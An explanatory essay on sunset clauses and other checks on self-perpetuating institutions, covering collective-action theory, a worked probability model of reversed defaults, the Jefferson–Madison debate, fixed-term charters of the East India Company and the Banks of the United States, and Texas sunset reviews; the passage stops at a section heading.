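# Sunset clauses and other checks on self-perpetuating institutions

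## Why institutions outlast their purpose, and how an end date changes that

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, an agency or a permission on a set date unless someone with the authority renews it. The practice is older than the term, and Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, reports that by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in North America had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws. One reason to use a sunset clause is that some organizations and rules, called self-perpetuating institutions, tend to continue whether or not they still serve their purpose.

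Governments and engineers have tried other remedies for the same problem, including term limits for officeholders, breakups of dominant firms, limits on how long charities may hold property, and expiry dates on the certificates that secure web traffic. The newest subjects of such limits are AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with limited human direction. The problem also arises in AI-run organizations, where AI systems make most of the day-to-day decisions.

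### Why institutions persist

Economists usually start with who gains and who pays. Suppose that each year a state licensing board costs each of five million residents $2 in higher prices and raises the income of each of 1,000 license holders by $10,000. Both totals come to $10 million. A license holder has good reason to attend hearings, pay association dues and call legislators. A resident has little reason to do the same, because even an hour of her time is worth more than the $2 the board costs her each year.

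The economist Mancur Olson made this argument standard with his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson (2008) explains in *collective action* that when many people benefit from a change, each of them gains whether or not she helped to bring it about, and no one person's effort can secure it, so most leave the work to others. A small group can overcome this with selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Olson called the usual result the "exploitation of the great by the small". In *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, Giberson mentions a football team that put together a $4 million lobbying campaign for public spending on a stadium, against opponents who raised $20,000.

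An institution's constituency is the people who gain from it and will defend it. A licensing board's constituency includes its staff, its members and the licensed profession.

Procedure also favors an institution's defenders, because a permanent law continues by default if nobody acts. Gersen distinguishes the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it, and judges it almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass a new law. Defenders can save an agency by winning in a committee, a chamber or the governor's office, whereas opponents must win in all of them. Changing or ending an institution becomes harder still as staff, clients and habits accumulate around it, a process known as entrenchment.

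Entrenched institutions can still end. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that only 27 of 421 US federal agencies had ended, but *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), which used a sample less biased toward durable agencies, counted 251 endings among 426 agencies created since 1946. Survival also doesn't show that an institution is useless. The default that an agency continues unless lawmakers end it also protects agencies that do necessary work from a majority that dislikes them for one session.

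### Four kinds of check

Reformers can act on the institution, on the people in it, on its size or on its property.

An end date limits how long an institution lasts. A sunset clause sets one for an agency or a law. A charter, the grant by which a state creates a corporation and fixes its powers, can also set one for the corporation. The equivalent in computer networks is an expiring credential, digital proof that a person or program may use a system. A term limit caps how long one person may hold an office but leaves the office in place. A break-up, the antitrust remedy that splits a firm into separate companies, limits size. It sometimes takes the form of a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds the firm's conduct, with or without an end date. Asset restrictions limit what an endowed body may own, how long it may keep its assets or what it may spend them on.

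These devices differ in how much effort it takes to trigger them. End dates and term limits take effect without any further decision, but a break-up requires somebody to bring a case and win it. Until then, the firm stays whole by default.

In US states, legislative staff or state auditors formally evaluate an agency before its end date, in a process called a sunset review. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, put the usual interval between end dates at four to twelve years and list four possible outcomes: the legislature may renew the agency unchanged, renew it with changes, merge it into another body or let it end.

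### The reversed default, worked through

In a simplified example that ignores veto overrides, an agency can change only if two legislative chambers and the governor all agree. Each of the three is 70 percent likely to favor keeping the agency, independently of the others.

If the agency's law is permanent, the agency ends only when all three want to end it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. Under a sunset clause, the agency survives only when all three want to keep it, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or 34.3 percent. With the same opinions, the agency's chance of survival drops from 97.3 percent to 34.3 percent. The clause changes the outcome only when the three disagree, because then no bill passes and the default applies. The probability that they disagree is 63 percent, which equals the drop in the agency's chance of survival.

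Even with 95 percent support from each actor, an agency has an 85.7 percent chance of passing a single review but only about a 54 percent chance of passing four in a row. With reviews every four to twelve years, four reviews take 16 to 48 years. An agency that nearly everyone wants to keep at any given moment would face almost even odds of disappearing in that time, so sunset clauses would remove useful agencies as well as useless ones.

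In practice, decision-makers are not independent. One party often controls both chambers and the governorship, and legislators and the governor hear from the same lobbyists and read the same review. Lewis expected a federal agency to be in most danger when the party that opposed its creation holds both Congress and the presidency, and he found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination.

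We can add this to the example by supposing that the three actors vote as a bloc some share of the time, and that the bloc has the same 70 or 95 percent chance of voting to keep the agency.

| Support from each actor | How often the three vote as a bloc | Agency survives, permanent law | Agency survives, sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | never | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 70% | half the time | 83.7% | 52.2% |
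| 70% | always | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | never | 99.99% | 85.7% |
| 95% | half the time | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| 95% | always | 95% | 95% |

The clause has less effect when the three actors tend to agree, and none when they always agree, because the default then never decides the outcome. If each actor has a 95 percent chance of supporting the agency at each review, the agency would survive four reviews about 81 percent of the time with actors who always agree, against 54 percent with actors who decide independently. Even the 81 percent figure assumes that each review is independent of the last. If the same party holds power for twenty years, an agency that passes its first review will probably pass the next.

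The example also assumes that opinions stay fixed when the default changes, and there is no reason to think they would. Legislators may accept a temporary law that they would have refused as a permanent one, and may then renew it with less scrutiny than a new proposal would get. For these reasons Gersen does not conclude that temporary laws are less likely to continue than permanent ones. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the permanent law that takes effect again when it expires, and on whether certain key legislators can accept a return to that law.

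### Jefferson, Madison and the nineteen-year law

American politicians understood the reversed default before anyone quantified it. The US Constitution forbids army appropriations for more than two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in 1787 because it would require Congress to debate the army again and vote on it in public. In the First Congress, James Madison proposed an end date for the Impost Act, a tax on imports. Some members thought this unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date the president or a single house could block the repeal, and Congress adopted the end date.

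Thomas Jefferson, then American minister in Paris, wanted to go much further. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), he argued from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its income without owning it. He reasoned that a man has no natural right to bind his land to pay his debts after he dies, because he could then consume the income of several generations in advance. Since what holds for each member of a society holds for all of them together, he concluded that no generation can bind the next. The historian Herbert Sloan notes that much of this was commonplace in the late eighteenth century.

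Jefferson calculated how long one generation's debts and laws could validly last. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could contract a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real populations turn over daily, so he used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon to work out a society with 23,994 births a year. It would contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21, and half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years, after which most of the adults who made a decision would be dead. He concluded that no debt, constitution or law could validly last longer, and that enforcing a constitution or law past that date was "an act of force and not of right".

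Jefferson anticipated the objection that a living majority can always repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that the power to repeal would be enough only if the will of the majority could always prevail "fairly and without impediment", which no government achieves. Representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, and bribery and private interest lead members astray. He concluded that a law that expires on a set date is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". He applied the same principle to lands given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges, to hereditary offices and to perpetual commercial monopolies.

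Madison received the letter months later and replied on 4 February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he divided public acts into constitutions, laws that create binding commitments such as debts, and ordinary laws, and saw a difficulty in letting each expire. He argued that a constitution with a fixed end date would lose the respect that comes with age and breed factions at every revision, and it might leave the country with no government if the replacement came late. Debts can serve people not yet born, as when a nation borrows to repel a conquest, and 19 years may be too short to repay them. The living also inherit the improvements the dead made, so in fairness they take on the obligations that came with them.

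Madison's practical objection to expiring ordinary laws was that, unless legislators always passed replacements in time, most property rights would become "absolutely defunct", and those who wanted the old distribution back would fight those who wanted a new one. Even before the laws expired, property would lose value as the date approached, steady work would become less attractive, and shrewd speculators would profit at everyone else's expense. He conceded that, because laws are hard to pass, the chance to reject one protects better against oppression than the power to repeal it. But the same difficulty can stop a renewal that nearly everybody needs. In the worked example, this happens in the 63 percent of cases in which the three actors disagree.

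A dispute over consent lay behind this. Madison held that people tacitly assent to established laws when they do not openly oppose them. Without that assumption, nobody who came of age in a society would be bound by its existing laws, including majority rule, until they had expressly agreed to them. Jefferson's scheme needs a similar assumption, since a person who turns 21 the day after a law passes lives under it for 19 years without having had a say.

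Madison's practical objection is strong against letting a whole legal code expire but much weaker against letting one agency expire, because the rest of the law stays in force if a licensing board lapses. He allowed that the principle was useful "in some particular cases", and his support for an end date on the Impost Act fits that view. Jefferson also took a milder position later. In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, he still relied on mortality tables but asked only that a constitution provide an opportunity for revision every nineteen or twenty years, with the constitution remaining in force by default.

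### Five questions to ask of any check

Whether a check works depends on its details, and five questions bring them out.

The end may come on a set date, after a number of terms served, or upon a court's finding or some other event. A date requires no judgment when it arrives, but somebody has to choose it in advance. Kysar (2011) doubts that lawmakers can tell how long a provision should last or how much it should cover.

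Each additional actor who must agree to renewal makes expiry more likely, as the worked example shows, unless the actors act together. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarizes a 2025 study of state laws, Quandt concludes that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice.

Agency staff work full time on a subject that most state legislators see for only part of the year, and Baugus and Bose treat this gap in knowledge as a main reason why legislatures want sunset reviews. Gersen expects repeated decisions to bring new information into policy, but Kysar disputes that they tend to do so. What a reviewer can know depends largely on whether anyone outside the agency gathers evidence between one sunset date and the next.

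Wind-down is the handling of an institution's staff, property, duties and records after it ends, and it often amounts to a transfer. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal transport regulator, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. *After the sunset* finds that a temporary law can also keep affecting how people comply after it lapses, including in matters that never depended on enforcement.

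The people who run an institution may be able to sway the renewal decision or escape it. When the end date is known, a constituency knows when to lobby, and legislators can hint at abolition to collect donations. Baugus and Bose expected this to be the main purpose of sunset reviews but found only weak circumstantial evidence for it in many states. Supporters can also avoid a separate vote by putting the renewal in a bill that legislators feel they must pass, such as one that keeps the government funded. Anyone who wants the agency to lapse must then be willing to block the whole bill.

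## Companies chartered for a fixed term: the East India Company and the Banks of the United States

Parliament and Congress put end dates on companies long before American states put them on agencies. A fixed-term charter gave a company its legal existence, its special privileges or both for a set number of years, often twenty. The government could also bind itself for the same period, as Congress did when it chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and agreed not to establish another national bank for twenty years.

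Renewal gave the state bargaining power because the company needed a new law to continue, while the state could let the charter lapse by doing nothing. How much power it gave depended on what each side would lose if the charter lapsed. Suppose a renewed charter is worth £10 million to a company, and the government would have to spend £4 million to replace the company's services. The company will accept any terms that cost it less than £10 million. The government would give up as much as £4 million to avoid a lapse, but it will try to give up nothing. If the company then takes on so much public work that replacing it would cost £30 million, the government can still threaten to refuse renewal, but the company has less reason to believe the threat.

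### The East India Company's renewals

The East India Company, an English company founded in 1600, held a monopoly on trade with Asia and came to govern much of India. According to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, Parliament kept control of the company by extending its charter for only twenty years at a time, and the acts of 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853 gradually took away its commercial rights.

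The East India Company lost least in its 1793 renewal. The *East India Company Act 1793* let it keep its exclusive trade, with some restrictions, for twenty years from 1 March 1794. After that, Parliament could end the monopoly on three years' notice. Unlike a sunset clause, this rule let the monopoly continue past 1814 unless Parliament acted to end it.

In 1813 Parliament opened the trade with India to other merchants but left the company its monopoly on the China tea trade. It also asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all the company's territories and required the company to admit Christian missionaries. In 1833 Parliament ended the China monopoly. According to The Victorian Web, this encouraged private traders to smuggle more Indian opium into China. Parliament also gave the Board of Control, the government body that supervised the company, full authority over it, and allowed the company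 to go on governing India until 30 April 1854.

Accounts differ on whether the 1853 act set a fixed term. UK Parliament counts it among the twenty-year grants, whereas Careers360's *Charter Act of 1813, 1833, 1853*, a brief guide for exam candidates, says it gave the company no definite extension. Company rule ended five years later.

The company gained territory while it was losing its trading rights. Two governors-general, Marquess Wellesley (1798–1805) and the Marquess of Hastings (1813–23), added land through conquest and alliance. A review every twenty years could do little about a war that began and ended between reviews, and Wellesley's whole term fell between two renewals. By 1856 the company or its allies ruled all of the subcontinent up to the Himalayas and much of Burma.

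The bargaining example suggests why Parliament ended the company's trade monopoly but let it keep governing India. Private merchants could take over the trade as soon as the law let them in, but nobody else was ready to govern the company's territories, so a lapse there would have caused the trouble Madison described to Jefferson.

Company rule ended because Indians rose against the company's oppressive government in 1857. The company's army regained control with great brutality, but the Government of India Act of August 1858 transferred its territories and armed forces to the Crown and replaced its directors with a Secretary of State advised by a council. The company continued to exist, and its stock still carried a dividend. In 1873 Parliament passed an act to redeem the dividend and dissolve the company, which ceased to exist on 1 June 1874.

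### One vote in each chamber: the First Bank

Congress let two bank charters expire. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed the First Bank of the United States. The government supplied $2 million of its $10 million in capital, and people could pay federal taxes with its notes. According to Cowen's *The First Bank of the United States*, the bank held federal money, lent to the government, moved the government's funds between cities without charge and restrained state banks that issued too many notes.

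The House took up renewal of the Bank's charter in March 1808, almost three years before it ended, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended renewal the following March. A House committee agreed in February 1810, but the bill stalled on the floor in April, and the stockholders tried again in December. On 24 January 1811 the House rejected the bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate split 17 to 17 on 20 February, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the Bank. The Bank closed on 3 March.

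The charter's end date decided the outcome. If the charter had been permanent and the same legislators had voted the same way on a bill to repeal it, the repeal would have passed the House by one vote and the Senate on Clinton's vote. It would then have gone to President James Madison, who supported the Bank and could have vetoed the bill. The Bank's opponents were far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Madison had opposed the Bank in 1791 but by then thought that precedent had settled the question, a view consistent with his 1790 reply to Jefferson.

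Cowen concludes that the Bank lost its charter for reasons that had "precious little to do with banking". Its opponents claimed, for instance, that foreigners controlled it because they owned three-quarters of the stock, although foreign stockholders could not vote for directors. The encyclopedia entry *Bank of the United States* gives more weight to economic interest, since state-chartered banks stood to gain from losing a competitor that also policed them. In this case, Olson's small group, the state banks, wanted the institution to end, and because the charter had an end date, they only had to stop the renewal bill.

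### Biddle's defense of the Second Bank

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, again for twenty years. According to Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States*, the Bank had $35 million in capital and eventually 25 branches, against eight for the First Bank. The federal government owned a fifth of it, which made the government its largest single stockholder (Hammond 1947). The president also appointed five of its 25 directors. *The "Monster" of Chestnut Street* (Davies 2008) reports that by the time Andrew Jackson won the presidency in 1828, the Bank held a third of the banking system's deposits and specie (gold and silver coin) and made a fifth of the country's loans.

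Jackson distrusted banks and thought this one had too much power outside the control of Congress, the president and the voters. In 1829 he proposed making it an arm of the Treasury. In December 1831, with an election approaching, he signaled that he might make peace with it. A fixed term is supposed to produce this kind of bargain, but Nicholas Biddle, the Bank's president since 1823, offered no substantial changes to the charter.

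Biddle asked Congress in January 1832 to renew the Bank's charter, four years before it ran out. Senators Henry Clay and Daniel Webster, who supported the Bank, believed Jackson was more likely to sign before the election than after it, and Clay wanted the Bank as an issue in his own presidential campaign. Both chambers passed the bill comfortably. Jackson vetoed it on 10 July 1832, calling the Bank unconstitutional and a monopoly that made the rich richer. Congress failed to override the veto, and Jackson went on to beat Clay in a landslide.

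Davies calls Biddle's early application to renew the charter a strategic blunder. But Biddle could not have outwaited a re-elected Jackson, because the charter would expire in 1836 and Jackson would hold office until 1837. Unless Jackson lost, Biddle needed either his consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the charter had been permanent, Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal it, and he could not have persuaded the Congress of 1832 to do so.

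Biddle had been spending the Bank's money on its defense since Jackson's first public attack. Campbell's *Bankrolling the Republic* estimates that the Bank spent between $50,000 and $100,000 on agents and on printing and distributing reports, articles and pamphlets from the start of Jackson's presidency to the veto. The estimate is a range because Biddle kept some of his dealings out of the Bank's books, leaving the records incomplete. Over the same period the Bank lent perhaps $100,000 to newspaper editors and $150,000 to $200,000 to members of Congress. One agent, the editor John Norvell, entertained Pennsylvania legislators, lent them five to twenty dollars each without expecting it back, and begged Biddle to burn the letter in which he said so. Biddle also lent $15,000 of his own money to James Watson Webb, a New York editor, without taking the loan to the board. Thomas Cadwalader, a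 director and close ally, considered resigning over Biddle's secret dealings with editors.

Accounts differ on how corrupt this was. Davies writes that Biddle bribed editors and lawmakers. Campbell thinks the secret loans to editors amounted to bribery but sees most of the other lending as ordinary business. By the Senate's figures, which are higher than Campbell's own estimate, the Bank lent members of Congress about $237,000 in 1826, before Jackson's election, and about $239,000 in 1834. Some of the payments that critics counted as bribes were probably congressional salaries, which the Bank paid on the Treasury's behalf. Campbell is more troubled by the Bank's spending, because much of it was meant to influence voters. That effort failed. The Bank's allies in the press were poor businessmen, and an officer at its Richmond branch warned that favorable material would give the Bank's opponents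 something to attack.

In the fall of 1833 Jackson began moving federal deposits from the Bank to friendly state banks, known as "pet" banks. Biddle responded by sharply cutting the Bank's own loans and ordering state banks to settle their debts in gold or silver at once. The Bank routinely held large quantities of state bank notes and could demand gold or silver for them at any time. Most state banks kept little of either, so such demands forced them to lend less. By the next spring the Bank's assets had fallen by a fifth, firms were failing and workers were losing their jobs.

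Any bank that lost its largest depositor would have had to lend less, but Davies judges that Biddle cut lending much further to make Jackson restore the deposits and accept a new charter. In February 1834 Biddle wrote that "all the other Banks and all the merchants may break" but that his own would not. Delegations of businessmen begged Jackson to give way, but he refused. Biddle had shown voters the power that Jackson had been warning them about. The public and many of the Bank's supporters turned against Biddle, who had to relent, and in April 1834 the House voted against a new charter.

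The Bank kept operating after its federal charter expired in 1836. Biddle obtained a charter from Pennsylvania and kept the head office open as a private state bank, which collapsed in 1841 amid mismanagement and allegations of fraud. Congress had ended the Bank's federal privileges but could not stop a state from chartering the same organization.

### What ending the banks cost

Closing the First Bank did the clearest harm during the War of 1812. The number of state banks rose from 117 in 1811 to 143 in 1812, and each could issue its own notes. When British raids set off bank panics in 1814, many state banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver coin, and the notes lost value at different rates in different places. The Treasury had no single bank that could lend to it quickly and no easy way to move money around the country. One congressman reported in 1814 that it could not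 pay its stationery bill.

The War of 1812 would have strained federal finances even with a national bank. A British blockade cut off trade, and with it the tariffs that supplied most federal revenue. Liberty Fund's *Thomas Jefferson and The National Bank Question Yet Again* attributes the growth in bank notes to private banks' lending as the government borrowed for the war. The loss of the Bank more directly explains the Treasury's trouble moving funds.

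Replacing the Bank also took years. New York businessmen petitioned for a new one in January 1814, two plans by Representative John C. Calhoun failed that year, and Madison backed the idea and then withdrew his support. He did not sign the Second Bank's charter until April 1816. A lapse is hard to reverse because the replacement has to overcome the same obstacles that stopped the renewal.

Historians find it harder to say how much harm the end of the Second Bank did. Economists have estimated that the money supply grew by an average of 30 percent a year between 1834 and 1836, as the pet banks lent freely and speculators bought land. A financial panic followed in 1837, and then a depression that lasted until 1843. Davies notes that the causes are much debated. Much of the boom came after Jackson had started to move the deposits but before the charter expired, so if the Bank War caused the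 boom, the loss of the deposits probably contributed more than the end date did.

The size of the loss also depends on what the Bank had been doing, and historians disagree about that. The economic historian Richard Sylla told Davies that Biddle was arguably the world's first self-conscious central banker, and other historians credit the Bank's loans with helping to prevent bank failures in 1825. Hill maintains that the Bank was not a lender of last resort, which lends to banks when nobody else will, that it could manage money and credit only in a rudimentary way, and that its policies deepened the slump after 1819. If the Bank sometimes steadied the economy and sometimes worsened its slumps, the loss was smaller than Sylla's description implies.

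The country went 77 years without a comparable institution, until Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Congress extended its charter indefinitely in 1927, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the system's twelve regional banks. Unlike the earlier banks, the Federal Reserve had a public board in Washington over its regional banks, so Congress removed the end date from an institution that already had more continuous public supervision.

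### How American corporations lost their end dates

State legislatures once limited the lives of ordinary companies too. Schwartz's *Finite Ventures* finds that early state codes required corporations to have a fixed term, often no more than 20 years, as in New York's 1811 law for manufacturers. Justice Louis Brandeis surveyed these laws in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933, available on FindLaw), a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. He wrote that until about 1875, states generally limited corporations to 20, 30 or 50 years. Legislators feared that perpetual companies would absorb capital and cause evils like those of mortmain, the permanent holding of land by churches and other perpetual bodies.

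Early in the nineteenth century, a business usually needed its own act of the legislature to incorporate. General incorporation laws, which let anyone who met the conditions form a corporation, gradually replaced these special charters. *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters* models the change as a tipping process that began in the states that suffered most in the financial crisis of the late 1830s, with each state's move putting pressure on others. The early general laws still restricted corporations heavily, which Lamoreaux and Novak trace to a worry that the wealthy and powerful could use the corporate form to entrench their advantages.

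Competition among states then made such restrictions hard to keep. A corporation could take its charter in one state and do business in another, and from 1892 New Jersey law expressly allowed a company to do all its business elsewhere. New Jersey also let corporations own stock in other corporations, which New York mostly forbade. A strict state lost fees, taxes and influence over companies that still operated inside its borders. In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modeled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. In the first seven months of 1899 New Jersey chartered 1,336 corporations with more than $2 billion in authorized capital. New York loosened its laws in 1890, 1892 and 1901. Brandeis called the contest a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Wealthy families later moved their trusts to permissive states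 for similar reasons. The same freedom to choose a state matters for legal forms that let a company operate without human managers.

Brandeis was defending Florida's tax, and his best evidence of competition concerns limits on capital and on owning other companies. By his dating, limits on duration began to fade around 1875, before New York and New Jersey were competing intensely. Some evidence suggests that perpetual life was also a selling point. *The Historical Race* quotes a 1902 advertisement in which a firm offered Delaware corporations with "Perpetual Charters" and a low tax rate. A register from the New Jersey State Library lists a wood-turning company formed in December 1879 with an end date of 1 January 1890, and companies formed in 1905 and 1911 whose terms are "Perpetual". These entries show that the practice changed but do not explain why.

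The early codes required every company to have an end date. Delaware's *Laws of Delaware* of 1899 required founders to declare whether their corporation would be perpetual and, if not, when it would end. Under Delaware's current law, a corporation lasts forever unless its charter sets an end date.

Some investors insist on a fixed term. Private equity and venture capital funds, which pool investors' money to buy companies or back new ones, usually last ten years, with a possible two-year extension. Schwartz argues that a fixed term limits agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when managers serve themselves, because managers who want to raise another fund must show results by a known date. The incentive is weaker for managers who do not plan to raise money again. Shareholders can extend a fixed-term corporation's life by amending its charter or merging it into another company, but managers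 cannot do so alone. In Uruguay, where the law still limits corporations to thirty years, shareholders can vote to revive an expired company, and those who vote against it can demand to be paid for their shares.

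## State sunset laws in the United States: Colorado, Texas and their results

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, about a century after states began to drop end dates for corporations. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), such a law requires the legislature to regularly review and reauthorize many agencies.

Common Cause, a citizens' lobby for accountable government, wrote a model sunset bill that most adopting states followed. According to Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, its main aim was to use the threat of abolition to make legislators evaluate programs thoroughly. Three more states passed sunset laws in 1976 and 19 in 1977, and the total reached 36 by 1981. Congress has used end dates only for particular laws.

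A 1981 study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson found that states that adopted sunset laws tended to have large bureaucracies, little party conflict and less professional legislatures. Daniels concludes that a weak legislature used sunset review to gain power over the bureaucracy and perhaps the governor.

Many part-time legislatures had few professional staff, which made the reviews hard to carry out. Baugus and Bose estimate that a review takes several hundred to several thousand hours. At 1,000 hours each, a state that reviews 22 agencies every two years would need five or six full-time analysts. By 1990 twelve states had repealed or suspended their laws. Richard Kearney surveyed the states that year and found weak legislative capacity in all twelve except Illinois. Some, including Delaware and Nevada, later returned to sunset review. Florida repealed its law in 2011.

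The surviving laws differ in which agencies they cover and who reviews them. Colorado's Department of Regulatory Agencies, part of the executive branch, reviews only licensing and regulatory boards. Colorado also requires a "sunrise" review, in which supporters of a new board must justify it before the legislature creates it. Texas reviews a selected list of agencies through a commission that the legislature controls. In 2010, ten states had laws that covered all agencies created by statute.

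### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other bodies for review over twelve years. Most courts and public universities are exempt.

An agency due to expire in 2027 had to submit a self-evaluation by September 2025 that described its work, supplied performance data and identified possible problems. The agency also had to list every report that state law requires it to write and say whether anybody still needs each one.

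The commission's staff then check the agency's account and do their own research. They may attend the agency's closed meetings and read its confidential files, including correspondence with its lawyers. The commission can also subpoena witnesses and records. These powers reduce the advantage that full-time officials have over part-time legislators. Staff also take comments from the public and keep them confidential from the agency and the commission's members, so a nurse can criticize the board that controls her license without the board finding out.

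State law requires the staff to assess whether the agency has achieved its goals, whether it duplicates another agency's work, whether a less restrictive method would protect the public, and whether closing it would cost the state federal money. They must now also assess how the agency uses and oversees AI systems. For a licensing board, they consider whether private certification or the enforcement of other laws could serve the same purpose.

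Next, the staff publish their recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing and meets again to vote. The commission has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. A legislator who has served a full four-year term cannot be reappointed for the next one, and the chair alternates between Senate and House appointees every two years. These rules make it harder for an agency to cultivate a permanent ally on the commission.

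The commission then has a bill drafted. The legislature can amend it like any other bill and can continue the agency for up to 12 years. The governor can veto it. If no bill becomes law, the state abolishes the agency, usually on 1 September of that odd-numbered year, but the agency can keep its full powers for up to one more year to finish its business.

At the end of the wind-down year, the agency's rules expire unless another law preserves them, and its unspent money lapses. Its property and records go to the comptroller (the state's chief financial officer) or to an agency the governor chooses. Its bonds and contracts remain valid, and the governor must name an agency to honor them. Madison had warned Jefferson that expiring laws would destroy property rights, and these provisions protect people who lent money to the agency or signed contracts with it.

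### What the Texas counts measure

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that the state has conducted 603 reviews since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7 percent of reviews) and another 54 (about 9 percent) while transferring or consolidating their functions. Baugus and Bose collected results from 11 states, mostly for shorter periods.

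| State and period | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1977–2025, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7.0% |
| Texas, 1977–2025, functions moved or merged | 603 | 54 | 9.0% |
| Texas, 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 17.7% |
| Ohio, 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 28.8% |
| Nine other states, 2007–2014 | 152 | 11 | 7.2% |

Ohio's rate is high because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware together carried out 48 reviews and ended nothing. The Texas figure for 2006–2013 is close to the 16 percent that the commission's two categories add up to, so Baugus and Bose probably counted mergers as endings.

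The 7 percent rate understates the risk to agencies that Texas can close, because it includes reviews of river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, which the sunset process cannot abolish. Nine of the 12 bodies under review in the 2024–25 cycle had this protection. The commission also counts reviews rather than agencies, so an agency that passes four reviews is counted four times. At a steady 7 percent risk per review, an agency would have about a 75 percent chance of passing four, which takes 48 years on a 12-year cycle.

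The counts also do not show how many agencies would have ended without the law. More than half of the federal agencies in Lewis's sample ended even though Congress had no general sunset law.

Most reviews change an agency without abolishing it. In an unscientific sample of 15 reviews from several states, Baugus and Bose found that five laws or boards continued with no significant changes, seven continued with changes, two ended and one decision was deferred. In Texas, the legislature has adopted 80 percent of the commission's statutory recommendations since 2001. One review of the alcohol regulator cut the number of license and permit types from 75 to 36. Other reviews ended licensing for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. Counts of abolished agencies leave out these changes, which may matter more to the people the agencies regulate.

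The commission also reports $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the legislature gave it, though these are its own figures and include forecasts. For the 2025 cycle, it expects net savings of $135 million over five years. That estimate includes more than $147 million in gross savings that depend on the prison system moving inmates into rehabilitation programs faster. The legislature ordered the prison department to draw up a plan to do this, but if the plan fails, the cycle's other changes will probably cost more than they save.

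Returns may also have fallen. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose estimated that Texas had saved about $784 million by 2009 at a cost of $28.6 million, or $27 for each dollar spent. If the two estimates are comparable, reviews since then have returned roughly $9 per dollar. If the savings are real, that would still be a good return.

### The Texas Lottery Commission

The sunset review of the Texas Lottery Commission found that its members often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for the agency. In 2025 legislators introduced a bill in each chamber to continue the commission, but neither passed, so the state abolished it on 1 September, although its work continues.

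The renewal bills failed, but Texas kept its lottery because the legislature passed a separate bill that moved the lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. That bill also included many of the changes the reviewers had recommended, set a new end date of 1 September 2029 for the lottery and ordered a limited review before then. This left the lottery under much closer supervision than an ordinary renewal, which could have lasted 12 years.

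The transfer added work to a department that already had problems. A 2020–21 review of the licensing department found that decades of taking over new and troubled programs had stretched it so much that further additions could harm its service. If legislators keep settling sunset disputes by moving programs there, they will reduce the number of agencies but enlarge one that is harder to close.

### Bargaining over a bill that must pass

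A renewal bill gives its opponents leverage when the state cannot do without the agency. Baugus and Bose think this leverage is the main reason legislatures keep sunset laws. Once a legislature creates an agency, the governor runs it, and its policies tend to drift toward the governor's preferences. The legislature could cut the agency's budget, but the agency often sits inside a larger department, and a threat to cut the whole department's budget is rarely credible. A sunset date lets legislators single out one agency, which then needs their approval to survive. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that with sunset review "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact".

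Agencies will take the threat of sunset seriously only if legislators occasionally let an important one lapse. Baugus and Bose cite the Texas board that licensed dentists, which lapsed after it failed to reach the compromise the legislature wanted with another board. Texas evidently restored a dental regulator, since the State Board of Dental Examiners is scheduled for review in 2033.

Legislators can use the same leverage for purposes unrelated to the agency. The Texas Medical Board is also due for review in 2033. Suppose nearly everybody wants it to continue, but one powerful committee chair wants a tax cut that would fail on its own. Because the board has an end date, he can hold up its renewal until his colleagues accept the tax cut. Without the end date, the board's supporters would not have to make that concession to keep it.

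This threat is stronger because the Texas legislature meets in regular session only every two years, starting in January of each odd-numbered year. If the 2033 session ended without a renewal, the board could keep working until 1 September 2034, four months before the next regular session. Only a special session, which the governor can call, could save it before then. Boards for nursing, pharmacy and dentistry are on the same schedule, so one legislator could hold up several renewals at once. The wind-down year gives the state time to repair a lapse, but it also makes blocking a renewal less risky for the person who does it.

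A legislature can weaken the tactic by moving an agency's end date or by transferring its work, as Texas did with the lottery. But both remedies require a bill, which the same person may also be able to block.

### Why most closures came early

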